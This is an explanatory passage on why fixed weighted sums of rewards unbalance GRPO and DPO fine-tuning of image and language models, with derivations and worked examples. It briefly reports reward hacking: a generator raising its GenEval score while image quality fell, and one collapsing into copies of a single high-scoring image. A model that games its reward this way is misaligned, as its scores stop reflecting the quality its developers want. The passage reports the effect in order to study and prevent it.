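# Why a fixed weighted sum of rewards leads to unbalanced preference-based fine-tuning

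## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on several rewards at once?

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, such as an image generator or a language model that has learned to imitate a large body of pictures or text. In preference-based fine-tuning, developers adjust the model so that its outputs suit people better, using a reward, which is a number that rates each output. A single reward rarely covers everything a developer wants. A picture of a shop sign should have the right letters and also look good, and a maths answer should be correct, follow the requested layout and not run on for pages. Developers therefore often use several rewards together. They usually multiply each reward by a weight, add the results and train on the total, which is called linear scalarisation. The scalarisation is fixed when the weights stay the same throughout training.

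### Reward models and preference data

A reward model, in the broad sense, is any model or rule that scores an output. Rule-based rewards use a program to check the output, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running generated code against tests. No such check exists for beauty or helpfulness, so developers train a neural network to predict human judgement.

The training data are usually comparisons. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the standard recipe for language models. Developers sample several responses to one prompt, typically four to nine, and human labellers rank them from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The reward model $r$ then learns scores that fit the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns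 scores into chances of winning:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices the labellers made. The formula depends only on gaps, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 100 to every score would not change any of the probabilities.

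A few rewards recur in research on this subject. Most of the image rewards below appear in *Flow-GRPO*, in which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The figures for HPSv2 come from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), and the text rewards come from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models.

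| Reward | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| OCR accuracy | How closely the lettering in the picture matches the requested text (OCR is optical character recognition) | 0 to 1 |
| GenEval | Whether an object detector finds the right number of objects, in the right colours and positions | At most 1 |
| PickScore | Predicted human preference, covering both match to the prompt and visual quality | No fixed bounds; about 21 to 24 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its fine-tuned versions |
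| HPSv2 | Predicted human preference, from a different set of comparisons | About 0.27 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.35 after fine-tuning |
| CLIPScore | Similarity of image and prompt, according to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions | A cosine similarity, which implementations multiply by different constants |
| DeQA | Technical image quality: distortion, damaged texture and similar flaws | At most 5 |
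| Aesthetic score | Predicted rating of beauty, from the image alone | 1 to 10, with most averages between 5 and 6 |
| Correctness (text) | Whether an answer or a call to an outside tool is right | Often 0 or 1; −3 to 3 for tool calls in *GDPO* |
| Format (text) | Whether the output has the required structure | 0 or 1 |
| Length (text) | Whether the response keeps to a length limit | Varies by experiment |

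DeQA and the aesthetic score are perceptual rewards, since they rate how an image looks. OCR accuracy and GenEval are rule-based, although each relies on a recognition model to analyze the image. The OCR reward is $r = \max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\, 0)$, where $N_e$ is the smallest number of character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text.

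The size of a score is a poor guide to what it means. PickScore and HPSv2 both come from fine-tuning OpenCLIP-H on human choices between pairs of images, yet PickScore values are near 22 and HPSv2 values are near 0.27. Scores also depend on the prompts. The untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has an average PickScore of 21.72 on one set of PickScore test prompts and 22.34 on DrawBench, a general set of prompts for image generators. That difference of 0.62 is large compared with the gains that many fine-tuning runs report.

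### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible outputs for each prompt. In one round of training the model generates some outputs and the reward model scores them. An update to the parameters then makes the high-scoring outputs more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The changed model generates a fresh batch, and the cycle starts again. Written as an objective, the policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ should maximise

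$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The expectation is the average reward over prompts and outputs. The other term penalizes the tuned model for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's distribution has moved from the original's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

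The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it should measure. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without the penalty, using only GenEval as the reward, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 but DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77. The model placed objects correctly, but the pictures looked visibly worse. With the penalty, accuracy again reached 0.95 and DeQA fell only to 4.01, though training took longer.

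### An image generator as a policy

A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. A diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, can also be treated as a policy. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning (2023)* recast those steps as a chain of decisions. At each step, the decision is which slightly cleaner image to produce, given the prompt, the step number and the current image. Only the finished image receives a reward. Because the model draws each cleaner image from a known distribution, a training program can compute how probable the draw was and raise or lower that probability.

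Flow-matching models, a newer family that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5, do not fit this scheme directly. They learn a velocity field that carries noise to a finished image along a fixed path, so the same starting noise always gives the same image, and finding the probability of a step takes a lot of computation. *Flow-GRPO* adds a little random noise at every step and corrects the path so that the overall distribution of images at each stage stays the same. Every step then becomes a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a simple formula. To save time, Liu and colleagues generated their training images in 10 steps instead of the 40 used for final images. The 10-step images are rougher, but training needs only their relative scores.

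### The GRPO advantage

An update needs to know which outputs count as good. A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of work on mathematical reasoning at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, settles the matter by comparison. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ outputs, and each output receives an advantage:

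$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

That is the score minus the group mean, over the group's standard deviation.

For example, suppose the prompt is for a sign that says "RESTAURANT", which has ten letters, and the four images in a group need zero, two, four and six character edits. Their OCR rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.7, so the deviations are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Their squares average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Some programs divide the sum of squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which shrinks all four advantages by the same factor.) *Flow-GRPO* uses groups of 24, but the arithmetic is the same.

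The sign of the advantage determines the direction of the update, and its size determines the strength. The update makes every denoising step that led to the first image more probable and every step that led to the fourth less probable. In a language model, each word of a response likewise shares that response's advantage. GRPO also limits the change in any one round. Once a step's probability has moved more than a small fraction in the favoured direction, a clipping rule ensures that moving it further no longer improves the training objective.

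With a single reward, the unit of measurement doesn't affect the advantages. If OCR accuracy ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the deviations and the standard deviation would both grow a hundredfold, so their ratio would stay the same. When every output in a group earns the same score, all deviations are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When scores vary only slightly, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* notes that questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong therefore produce larger advantages. For instance, a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 if it is the only correct one in a group of four, but 1.0 if two of the four are correct.

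### Where the weighted sum enters

Now suppose there are $K$ rewards. *APEX (2026)*, a study of image generators that train on four rewards together, writes the standard approach as a single combined reward:

$$R(x,y) = w_1 R_1(x,y) + w_2 R_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K R_K(x,y)$$

The weights are zero or positive and add up to one. Because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, maximising the average combined reward is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the average scores. In GRPO, the combined reward replaces $r$ in the advantage formula. The program adds the weighted rewards first and then standardises the result, an order called sum-then-normalise.

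Suppose the four restaurant signs also have aesthetic scores of 5.3, 5.5, 5.4 and 5.6, and each reward has a weight of one half. The totals are 3.15, 3.15, 3.0 and 3.0. Their mean is 3.075 and their standard deviation is 0.075, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The image with two wrong letters gets the same advantage as the one with none, because its aesthetic score is slightly higher. The update depends only on the totals, so it doesn't reflect how much each reward contributed, and a reward's influence can differ a good deal from the weight the developer chose for it.

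### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

Judging the result of such training is harder than with one reward, since there is often no single best model. Suppose a developer has four fine-tuned versions of a generator and measures legibility and beauty, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version | Legibility | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 |

B beats C on both rewards, so there is no reason to choose C. One result dominates another when it is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on at least one. Nothing in the table dominates A, B or D, and switching between any two of them raises one reward but lowers the other. The Pareto front is the set of achievable trade-offs in which no reward can rise without another falling. A, B and D are the developer's best estimate of it.

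A weighted sum picks a point from this set. With equal weights, the totals for A, B and D are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.50, so it picks B. Weights of 0.8 on legibility and 0.2 on beauty favour A, and swapping the weights favours D. A front can also contain points that no weights would select.

Hypervolume summarizes a set of results in one number. The analyst chooses a reference point and draws a rectangle from it to each result. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With more than two rewards, it is a volume. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the versions in the table have a hypervolume of 0.52, and C adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's.

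The choice of reference point can change how methods rank. Moving the point to (0.2, 0.3) shrinks the hypervolume to 0.15, all of it from B, because A and D now sit on the edges and add no area. For a single model, the hypervolume is the product of its gains over the reference, so a model that fails to improve on even one reward gets zero, however large its other gains. *APEX* uses the untuned model's scores as the reference in its main comparison, after dividing PickScore by 26, DeQA by 5 and the aesthetic score by 10. These divisors scale every hypervolume by the same factor, so they don't affect the ranking.

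### Why people add rewards, and where the fixed weights came from

Summing the rewards is attractive mostly for practical reasons, since it requires only one training run and one loss and produces one model. Clark and colleagues also tried training a separate set of add-on parameters for each reward and blending them afterwards. Blending gives fine control over style but requires a training run for every reward.

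Training on several rewards also makes each one harder to exploit. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score alone, the pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. Adding a reward for matching the prompt reduces how much total reward a model can gain this way. The protection is only partial, particularly when the rewards are closely related, as PickScore and HPSv2 are.

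The same work is the usual precedent for fixed weights. Its method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), works without sampling and comparing. It needs a differentiable reward, so that it can calculate how each small change to the image would alter the score and trace that information back through the denoising steps to the model's parameters. Rewards can then be combined by simply summing them in the loss. For their largest run, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Clark and colleagues weighted PickScore by 10, HPSv2 by 2 and the aesthetic score by 0.05. When the prompt asked for a raccoon washing dishes, the tuned model almost always drew one, while the original did so less than half the time. The tuned model also tended to add detail where the prompt called for a simple style.

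The largest of those weights is 200 times the smallest because, according to a footnote, the three rewards had gradients of widely different sizes, and gradient size determines how strongly each reward affects the parameters. The team tried a few settings and chose the weights by looking at sample images. The weights therefore both converted between units and expressed priorities, so nobody could infer the priorities from the weights alone.

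Fixed weights were then used with GRPO as well. *GDPO* (Liu et al.) describes the general practice for language models as summing all the rewards, with weights if some goals matter more than others, and applying GRPO directly to the sum. Unlike DRaFT, which applies each weight directly to the gradient of its reward, GRPO normalizes the whole sum using the group's mean and standard deviation before updating the parameters.

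## Why do equal weights not give rewards equal influence?

When GRPO standardises a weighted sum of rewards, each reward affects the advantage in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores within the group. Equal weights therefore give equal influence only when the standard deviations are equal, which they rarely are for rewards as different as OCR accuracy and an aesthetic score.

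### From chosen weight to effective weight

Take one prompt and a group of outputs. Output $i$ has score $r_m^{(i)}$ on reward $m$, and that reward has mean $\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$ across the group. The combined reward is $R^{(i)} = \sum_m w_m r_m^{(i)}$, and its group mean is $\sum_m w_m \mu_m$. Subtracting the mean leaves

$$R^{(i)} - \text{mean}(R) = \sum_m w_m \big(r_m^{(i)} - \mu_m\big)$$

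Dividing each deviation by its reward's standard deviation gives $z_m^{(i)} = (r_m^{(i)} - \mu_m)/\sigma_m$, the advantage output $i$ would have if $m$ were the only reward. Since the raw deviation equals $\sigma_m z_m^{(i)}$, the right-hand side becomes $\sum_m w_m \sigma_m z_m^{(i)}$.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the sum, which is $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the rewards within the group, with the variances on its diagonal. The advantage is therefore

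$$A^{(i)} = \sum_m \alpha_m z_m^{(i)}, \qquad \alpha_m = \frac{w_m \sigma_m}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

The coefficient $\alpha_m$ is the effective weight of reward $m$. All the rewards share the same denominator, so it cancels when one effective weight is divided by another:

$$\frac{\alpha_m}{\alpha_n} = \frac{w_m \sigma_m}{w_n \sigma_n}$$

Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *ParetoSlider*, which presents an image generator whose users can set the trade-off between rewards after training. Their version adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and this constant also cancels.

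For the four restaurant signs, the OCR rewards have a standard deviation of 0.224 and the aesthetic scores 0.112, so with equal weights OCR accuracy counts twice as much. The formula gives effective weights of 1.49 and 0.75. Both are high because the two rewards are negatively correlated in this group (−0.8), which leaves the weighted sum with a standard deviation of only 0.075. The sign with perfect lettering is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean on OCR and 1.34 below it on aesthetics, so its advantage is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, the same as before.

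### A worked example with a wide gap

The imbalance can be much larger than a factor of two. Suppose, for illustration, that within a group OCR accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.30 and the aesthetic score has one of 0.02, that the two are uncorrelated, and that each has a weight of one half. The weighted standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.01, and the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.1503$. The effective weights are then about 0.998 for OCR accuracy and 0.067 for the aesthetic score, a ratio of 15 to 1.

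When rewards are uncorrelated, the squares of their effective weights add up to one, and each square is that reward's share of the variance in the advantage. The aesthetic score's share is 0.4%. One wrong letter in a ten-letter sign lowers the OCR reward by 0.1. To make up for it, an image needs an aesthetic score 0.1 higher, which is five standard deviations of that score. If aesthetic scores follow a bell curve, one image scores that much higher than another about once in 5,000 pairs.

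The average level of a score plays no part. With OCR accuracy near 0.6 and aesthetic scores near 5.4, the aesthetic score makes up nine tenths of the total, and subtracting the mean removes all of it. The unit of measurement, however, matters a great deal:

| Change to the aesthetic score | Its spread | Effective weight of OCR accuracy | Effective weight of the aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
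| None | 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.067 |
| Add 100 | 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.067 |
| Multiply by 10 | 0.20 | 0.832 | 0.555 |
| Multiply by 15 | 0.30 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Multiply by 100 | 2.00 | 0.148 | 0.989 |

Every row describes the same pictures, with the same aesthetic ranking and the same weights. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the change of unit if there were only one reward, but in a sum the divisor is the standard deviation of the total, so it cannot correct each reward's unit separately.

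*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a change of unit can even reverse which of two outputs has the higher advantage. Suppose image $a$ has OCR accuracy 1.0 and aesthetic score 5.40, while image $b$ has 0.9 and 5.42. The plain sum is higher for $a$, but multiplying the aesthetic score by more than 0.1/0.02 = 5 makes it higher for $b$.

### Correlation with the advantage

Ichihara and colleagues, who work on language models, measure influence differently. They calculate the correlation between each reward and the advantage. With the weights set to one and a large group, it is

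$$\text{Corr}(r_m, A) = \frac{\sigma_m^2 + X_m}{\sigma\, \sigma_m}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total and $X_m$ is the sum of reward $m$'s covariances with the other rewards. In a group of ordinary size the same formula holds with the group's own variances and covariances, so the correlation differs from one group to the next.

If the rewards are uncorrelated, $X_m$ is zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_m/\sigma$, which is the effective weight. Ichihara and colleagues simulate two such rewards, both with mean 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, and in their plot of the advantages, the reward with the larger spread almost completely determines them.

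A reward's effective weight and its correlation with the advantage differ when rewards are correlated with each other, because the effective weight measures only that reward's contribution, while the correlation also reflects what it shares with the other rewards. In the restaurant group, the aesthetic score has an effective weight of 0.75, but its correlation with the advantage is −0.45. The prettier signs tended to have worse lettering, and lettering had twice the effective weight, so the update on balance favours less attractive pictures.

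The opposite can also happen. If the aesthetic score in the worked example had a correlation of 0.5 with OCR accuracy, its effective weight would still be only about 0.06, but its correlation with the advantage would be 0.55. Its average would probably rise during training because OCR accuracy was improving. A rise in a reward's average is therefore weak evidence that the reward had much influence of its own.

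### Removing the division does not remove the bias

Dividing by the standard deviation does not cause the imbalance. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division and uses $R^{(i)} - \text{mean}(R)$ as the advantage. The coefficients are then $w_m \sigma_m$, and their ratio is the same as before. Ichihara and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their measure, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number does not change a correlation.

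The bias lies deeper than GRPO, in the policy gradient itself. The gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters should move to raise the average reward. For reward $m$ and a given prompt it is

$$\nabla J_m = \mathbb{E}\big[r_m \nabla \log \pi\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r_m - \mu_m)\, \nabla \log \pi\big]$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in parameters that makes a given output more likely. The two forms are equal because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero: the probabilities of all outputs must add up to one, so they cannot all rise together. The second form is a covariance between the reward and $\nabla \log \pi$. A covariance can be no larger than the product of the two spreads (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives

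$$\|\nabla J_m\| \le \sigma_m \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2}$$

The square root depends only on the policy, so it is the same for every reward. Reward $m$ can therefore contribute at most $w_m \sigma_m$ times a common factor to the gradient of the weighted sum. The same product determines the effective weight, and this bound holds without any standardisation.

In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a related bound for language models trained on a single reward. Their upper limit on the gradient is proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$, so a spread a thousand times smaller lowers the limit a hundredfold. The bound applies even when the average reward is poor, so a model whose answers to a prompt are all equally bad gets almost no gradient from that prompt. The same holds at the start of each round of Proximal Policy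 Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO is based on.

The optimizer does not correct the imbalance either. Adam, the usual choice, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and in Razin and colleagues' experiments, prompts with small reward spreads still contributed almost nothing. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they studied, many such prompts had poor average rewards that fine-tuning barely improved. Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem. The same reasoning applies to rewards. Adam acts on the gradient after the rewards' contributions have been added together, so it cannot enlarge one reward's contribution alone.

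The inequality gives only an upper bound, and the actual gradient may be far below it. A reward that gave each image a random number would have a large spread but an average gradient of zero, since nothing the model could learn would raise it. Under sum-then-normalise, if this reward had a spread of 0.30 and replaced OCR accuracy in the worked example, it would still reduce the effective weight of the aesthetic score to 0.067 and would add only noise. The ratio $w_m \sigma_m : w_n \sigma_n$ is therefore exact for the advantage but only a rough guide to how far the model moves on each reward.

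A small spread in rewards also slows training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that in plain gradient training on one reward, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. This holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, because the scores can be in the right order and still be close together. Because multiplying a reward by $c$ multiplies its variance by $c^2$, they normalise their reward models before comparing them. GRPO's division has a similar effect when there is one reward, but when there are several, it helps a tightly bunched reward only if the others are tightly bunched too.

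### The same effect in preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of output pairs, without sampling new outputs during training. It makes the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers can use reward models to label the pairs. With several rewards, a simple approach is to generate a batch of images for each prompt, calculate the weighted sum of rewards for each image, and pair the highest-scoring image with the lowest. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) generate 16 images per prompt in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They warn that rewards with different ranges make balanced updates difficult in this setting.

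The sign of the difference in total reward between two images, $\sum_m w_m \Delta r_m$, determines which one wins. If the images are independent samples for the same prompt, $\Delta r_m$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_m$. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is the same for every reward, so $w_m \sigma_m$ again measures each reward's influence.

With the spreads from the worked example, and assuming bell-shaped scores, the winner has the higher OCR accuracy in 97.9% of pairs and the higher aesthetic score in 52.1%, so the label predicts which image has the higher aesthetic score barely better than chance. Choosing the best of 16 images doesn't help, because that image is on average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean in OCR accuracy and only 0.12 above it in aesthetic score.

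DPO loses even more information in one respect, because its labels record only which image won, whereas an advantage keeps a small term for beauty. A narrow win therefore counts as much as a wide one. In the 48% of pairs where the winner has the lower aesthetic score, training pushes the model towards the less attractive image.

Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with summed rewards in *BalancedDPO*, using the example of one reward that runs from 0 to 1 and another that runs from 1 to 100. A reward's range is only a rough guide to its spread, though. If a reward on a 100-point scale gave all the images for a prompt between 70.00 and 70.01 points, it would have very little influence on how the sum ranks them. *BalancedDPO* avoids the sum by labelling as preferred the image in each pair that the majority of reward models score higher. Only the order of each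 model's scores matters, so units and spreads have no effect.

Neither paper isolates the effect of raw spreads. The summed-reward baseline of Lee and colleagues adds scores already converted into win rates between 0 and 1. Tamboli and colleagues compare their method with a weighted sum of separate DPO losses, which use only each reward model's choice of preferred image, so raw spreads do not affect that baseline either. For offline pairs, the argument rests mainly on the algebra.

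### Does a saturated reward keep dominating?

*APEX* calls the effect "variance hijacking" and makes the stronger claim that OCR accuracy can stop improving early in training and still dominate the updates, which keeps the model from improving on the perceptual rewards. The evidence is a set of training curves with fixed equal weights, in which OCR accuracy levelled off near 0.88 while the aesthetic score stayed at about 5.4 out of 10.

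However, a reward can dominate only on prompts where the sampled outputs still differ on it. If every image in a group has perfect lettering, or every image fails equally badly, the OCR reward has zero spread and therefore zero effective weight. The other rewards then determine the whole advantage, however small their spreads, because the divisor in the effective-weight formula shrinks along with the numerator.

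However, a very small difference in spread is enough to make the rewards' influence unequal. The figures in the next table are again illustrative and assume groups of 24 images, equal weights, an aesthetic spread of 0.02 and uncorrelated rewards.

| Lettering in the group | OCR spread | Effective weight of OCR accuracy | Effective weight of the aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 images perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
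| One image has one wrong letter in ten | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One image scores zero | 0.20 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| Half the images score zero | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.040 |

If just one image out of 24 gets the lettering wrong, OCR accuracy has ten times the influence of the aesthetic score. The failed image gets a very large negative advantage, and the other 23 all get the same small bonus. The aesthetic score still separates those 23, but the differences are a tenth of what they would be in a group without a failure. As a model gets better at lettering, OCR accuracy therefore loses its influence on prompts where every image succeeds but still dominates where one fails, rather than fading smoothly.

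With an average of 0.88, OCR accuracy could have no influence or dominate nearly everywhere. Suppose the model always succeeds on 88% of prompts and always fails on the rest. Then OCR accuracy has no spread within any group, so it has no influence. Now suppose that on every prompt each image has an 88% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. The typical spread is $\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12} \approx 0.32$, slightly more than in the worked example, and about 95% of groups of 24 contain at least one failure. OCR accuracy would then dominate in nearly every group, even though its average has levelled off. Real prompts fall somewhere between these two cases, since short words are easier to render than long ones. Recording the spread within each group would show where they fall, but training curves show only averages.

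Dividing by the standard deviation does matter here. Suppose half the prompts are settled, meaning every image has perfect lettering, and the other half look like the worked example. With the division, the effective weight of the aesthetic score is 1 on the settled prompts and 0.067 on the others, or 0.53 on average, so OCR accuracy is far from the only influence. In Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.01 on settled prompts and 0.15 on the others, so OCR accuracy outweighs the aesthetic score across the batch. *APEX* describes a baseline that divides by the group's standard deviation. Its claim can hold there for prompts with mixed results, but something else must explain a stagnant aesthetic score on settled prompts.

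### Effective weights change with the prompt and over time

Fixing $w_m$ sets only one factor of the product $w_m \sigma_m$. The other factor, the reward's spread $\sigma_m$, depends on which outputs the current model produces for the current prompt. Razin and colleagues (2025) point out, for single rewards, that the same reward model can clearly separate one language model's outputs and give nearly identical scores to another's. Since each update changes the policy slightly, the spread of every reward can drift during training.

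Data in *MO-GRPO* suggest that the size of the imbalance depends on the kind of text. Ichihara and colleagues had Llama, an open-weight language model, translate English passages into Chinese, and scored the results with BLEURT, which measures accuracy, and TRank, which measures reading difficulty. On social media posts, the standard deviations were 0.096 for BLEURT and 1.047 for TRank, a ratio of 1 to 11. On transcribed speech, they were 0.063 and 1.532, a ratio of 1 to 24. With equal weights, the imbalance would be more than twice as large for speech. These figures measure spread across translations of different passages, whereas GRPO compares several translations of one passage, so the ratios within a GRPO group could differ. They still show that no single conversion factor between the two rewards fits every kind of text.

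The influence of a pass-or-fail reward on a single prompt can rise and fall during training, even though its weight stays at one half. If an output succeeds with probability $p$, the reward's spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When a generator never spells a long word correctly, the spread is zero and the generator learns nothing about lettering from that prompt. The spread rises sharply once a few attempts succeed, peaks at 0.5 when half of them do, and returns to zero when they all do.

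## What else goes wrong when rewards are added together?

Even if every reward had the same standard deviation within every group, so that equal weights gave equal influence, other problems would remain. Outputs with quite different rewards could still get the same advantage, credit for doing one thing well could get lost among the other scores, and an update that raises one reward could lower another. Papers on training with several rewards often present these problems alongside the variance effect.

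### Different rewards, same advantage

*GDPO*, by Liu and colleagues, considers the smallest possible group, two responses to one question, each scored on two yes/no rewards. Each reward is 0 or 1, so a response's total is 0, 1 or 2. The paper proposes standardising each reward separately and then adding the results (normalise-then-sum), instead of adding the rewards and then standardising the total (sum-then-normalise). The table gives the advantages of the worse and the better response.

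| Totals | Sum-then-normalise | Sum, minus the mean only (Dr. GRPO) | Normalise-then-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

(The standardised figures use a standard deviation with divisor $G-1$. With divisor $G$, 0.71 would become 1.) Under sum-then-normalise, a response that meets both requirements when the other response meets neither gets no more credit than one that is ahead on only one requirement. Liu and colleagues argue that it should get more.

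The loss comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the summed reward. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that this standard deviation depends on the rewards' variances and the covariances between them. When one response passes both checks and the other fails both, the two rewards are perfectly correlated. The gap between the totals doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantage doesn't change. Unequal spreads can't be the cause, because both rewards have the same spread in this case.

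It is debatable whether adding rewards causes this problem, because GRPO standardises any pair of unequal scores to −0.71 and +0.71 even with a single reward. A sign with one wrong letter therefore gets the same advantage as a sign with nine when each is compared with a perfect one. Omitting the division by the standard deviation restores the difference in size, although this did not improve training in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments. Normalise-then-sum also restores it, but only if the program doesn't standardise within the group again. Liu and colleagues rescale the combined advantages across the whole batch, which preserves the difference. *APEX* standardises them a second time within each group, which brings all three rows of the table back to 0.71.

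Ties between totals, like the one between two of the restaurant signs, are more clearly a result of the addition. Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths problem, with one point for a correct answer and one for keeping to a length limit:

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Sum-then-normalise | Normalise-then-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
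| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.58 |

A correct but long answer can get the same total reward as a wrong but short one. If that total is below the group's average, both answers get a negative advantage, and training makes the correct one less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen when correctness is one reward among several. It can't happen when correctness is the only reward, because a correct answer then never scores below the group's average.

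Normalise-then-sum breaks the tie in favour of the wrong answers. Three of the four answers are short and only two are correct, so the length reward has the smaller standard deviation (0.43 against 0.50), and missing it lowers an answer's total more after standardisation. The order of A and B therefore depends on which reward varies less in the group. If the standard deviations were equal, standardising would multiply both rewards by the same factor and the tie would remain.

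When every total in a group is the same, sum-then-normalise gives no signal. Liu and colleagues state that their method gives non-zero advantages to three responses with totals of (1, 1, 1), made up of (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, but it doesn't when the weights are equal. The standardised rewards are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), using the divisor $G$, and they cancel exactly. This happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have a constant sum, because each standardised reward is then the negative of the other. With three rewards the cancellation can be incomplete. If one of four responses passes only the first check, another only the second, and the remaining two only the third, every total is 1, but the separately standardised rewards add up to about 0.15 or −0.15.

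*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores. It trains image-captioning models with rewards for accuracy, coverage of the image and language quality. The paper proves that if the other outputs in a group stay fixed, the GRPO advantage of one output depends on its rewards only through their weighted sum. All combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum therefore produce the same update. These combinations form a line when there are two rewards, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more.

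In one of their illustrations, two competing captions have fixed rewards of (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), while a third could score (0.9, 0.5) or (0.7, 0.7). The third caption's total is 1.4 in both cases. With equal weights, its advantage is also 1.4 in both cases, though it matches the total only by coincidence. Normalise-then-sum gives the third caption an advantage of 0.79 when its scores are lopsided and 0.90 when they are balanced.

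The proof shows that separate standardisation generally breaks these particular ties. Ties can still occur, because normalise-then-sum also turns several rewards into one number. Two outputs in the same group tie whenever $\sum_m w_m r_m/\sigma_m$ is equal for both. Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantages each method can produce and treat a higher count as a richer signal. A higher count isn't necessarily better, though, since adding a random number to every reward would raise it further. A tie is a problem only if the outputs shouldn't tie. A developer who really values brevity as much as correctness has no reason to object to the tie between A and B. Most developers would object, on the grounds that the weights, or the addition itself, misstate what they want.

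### Images that are informative for only one reward

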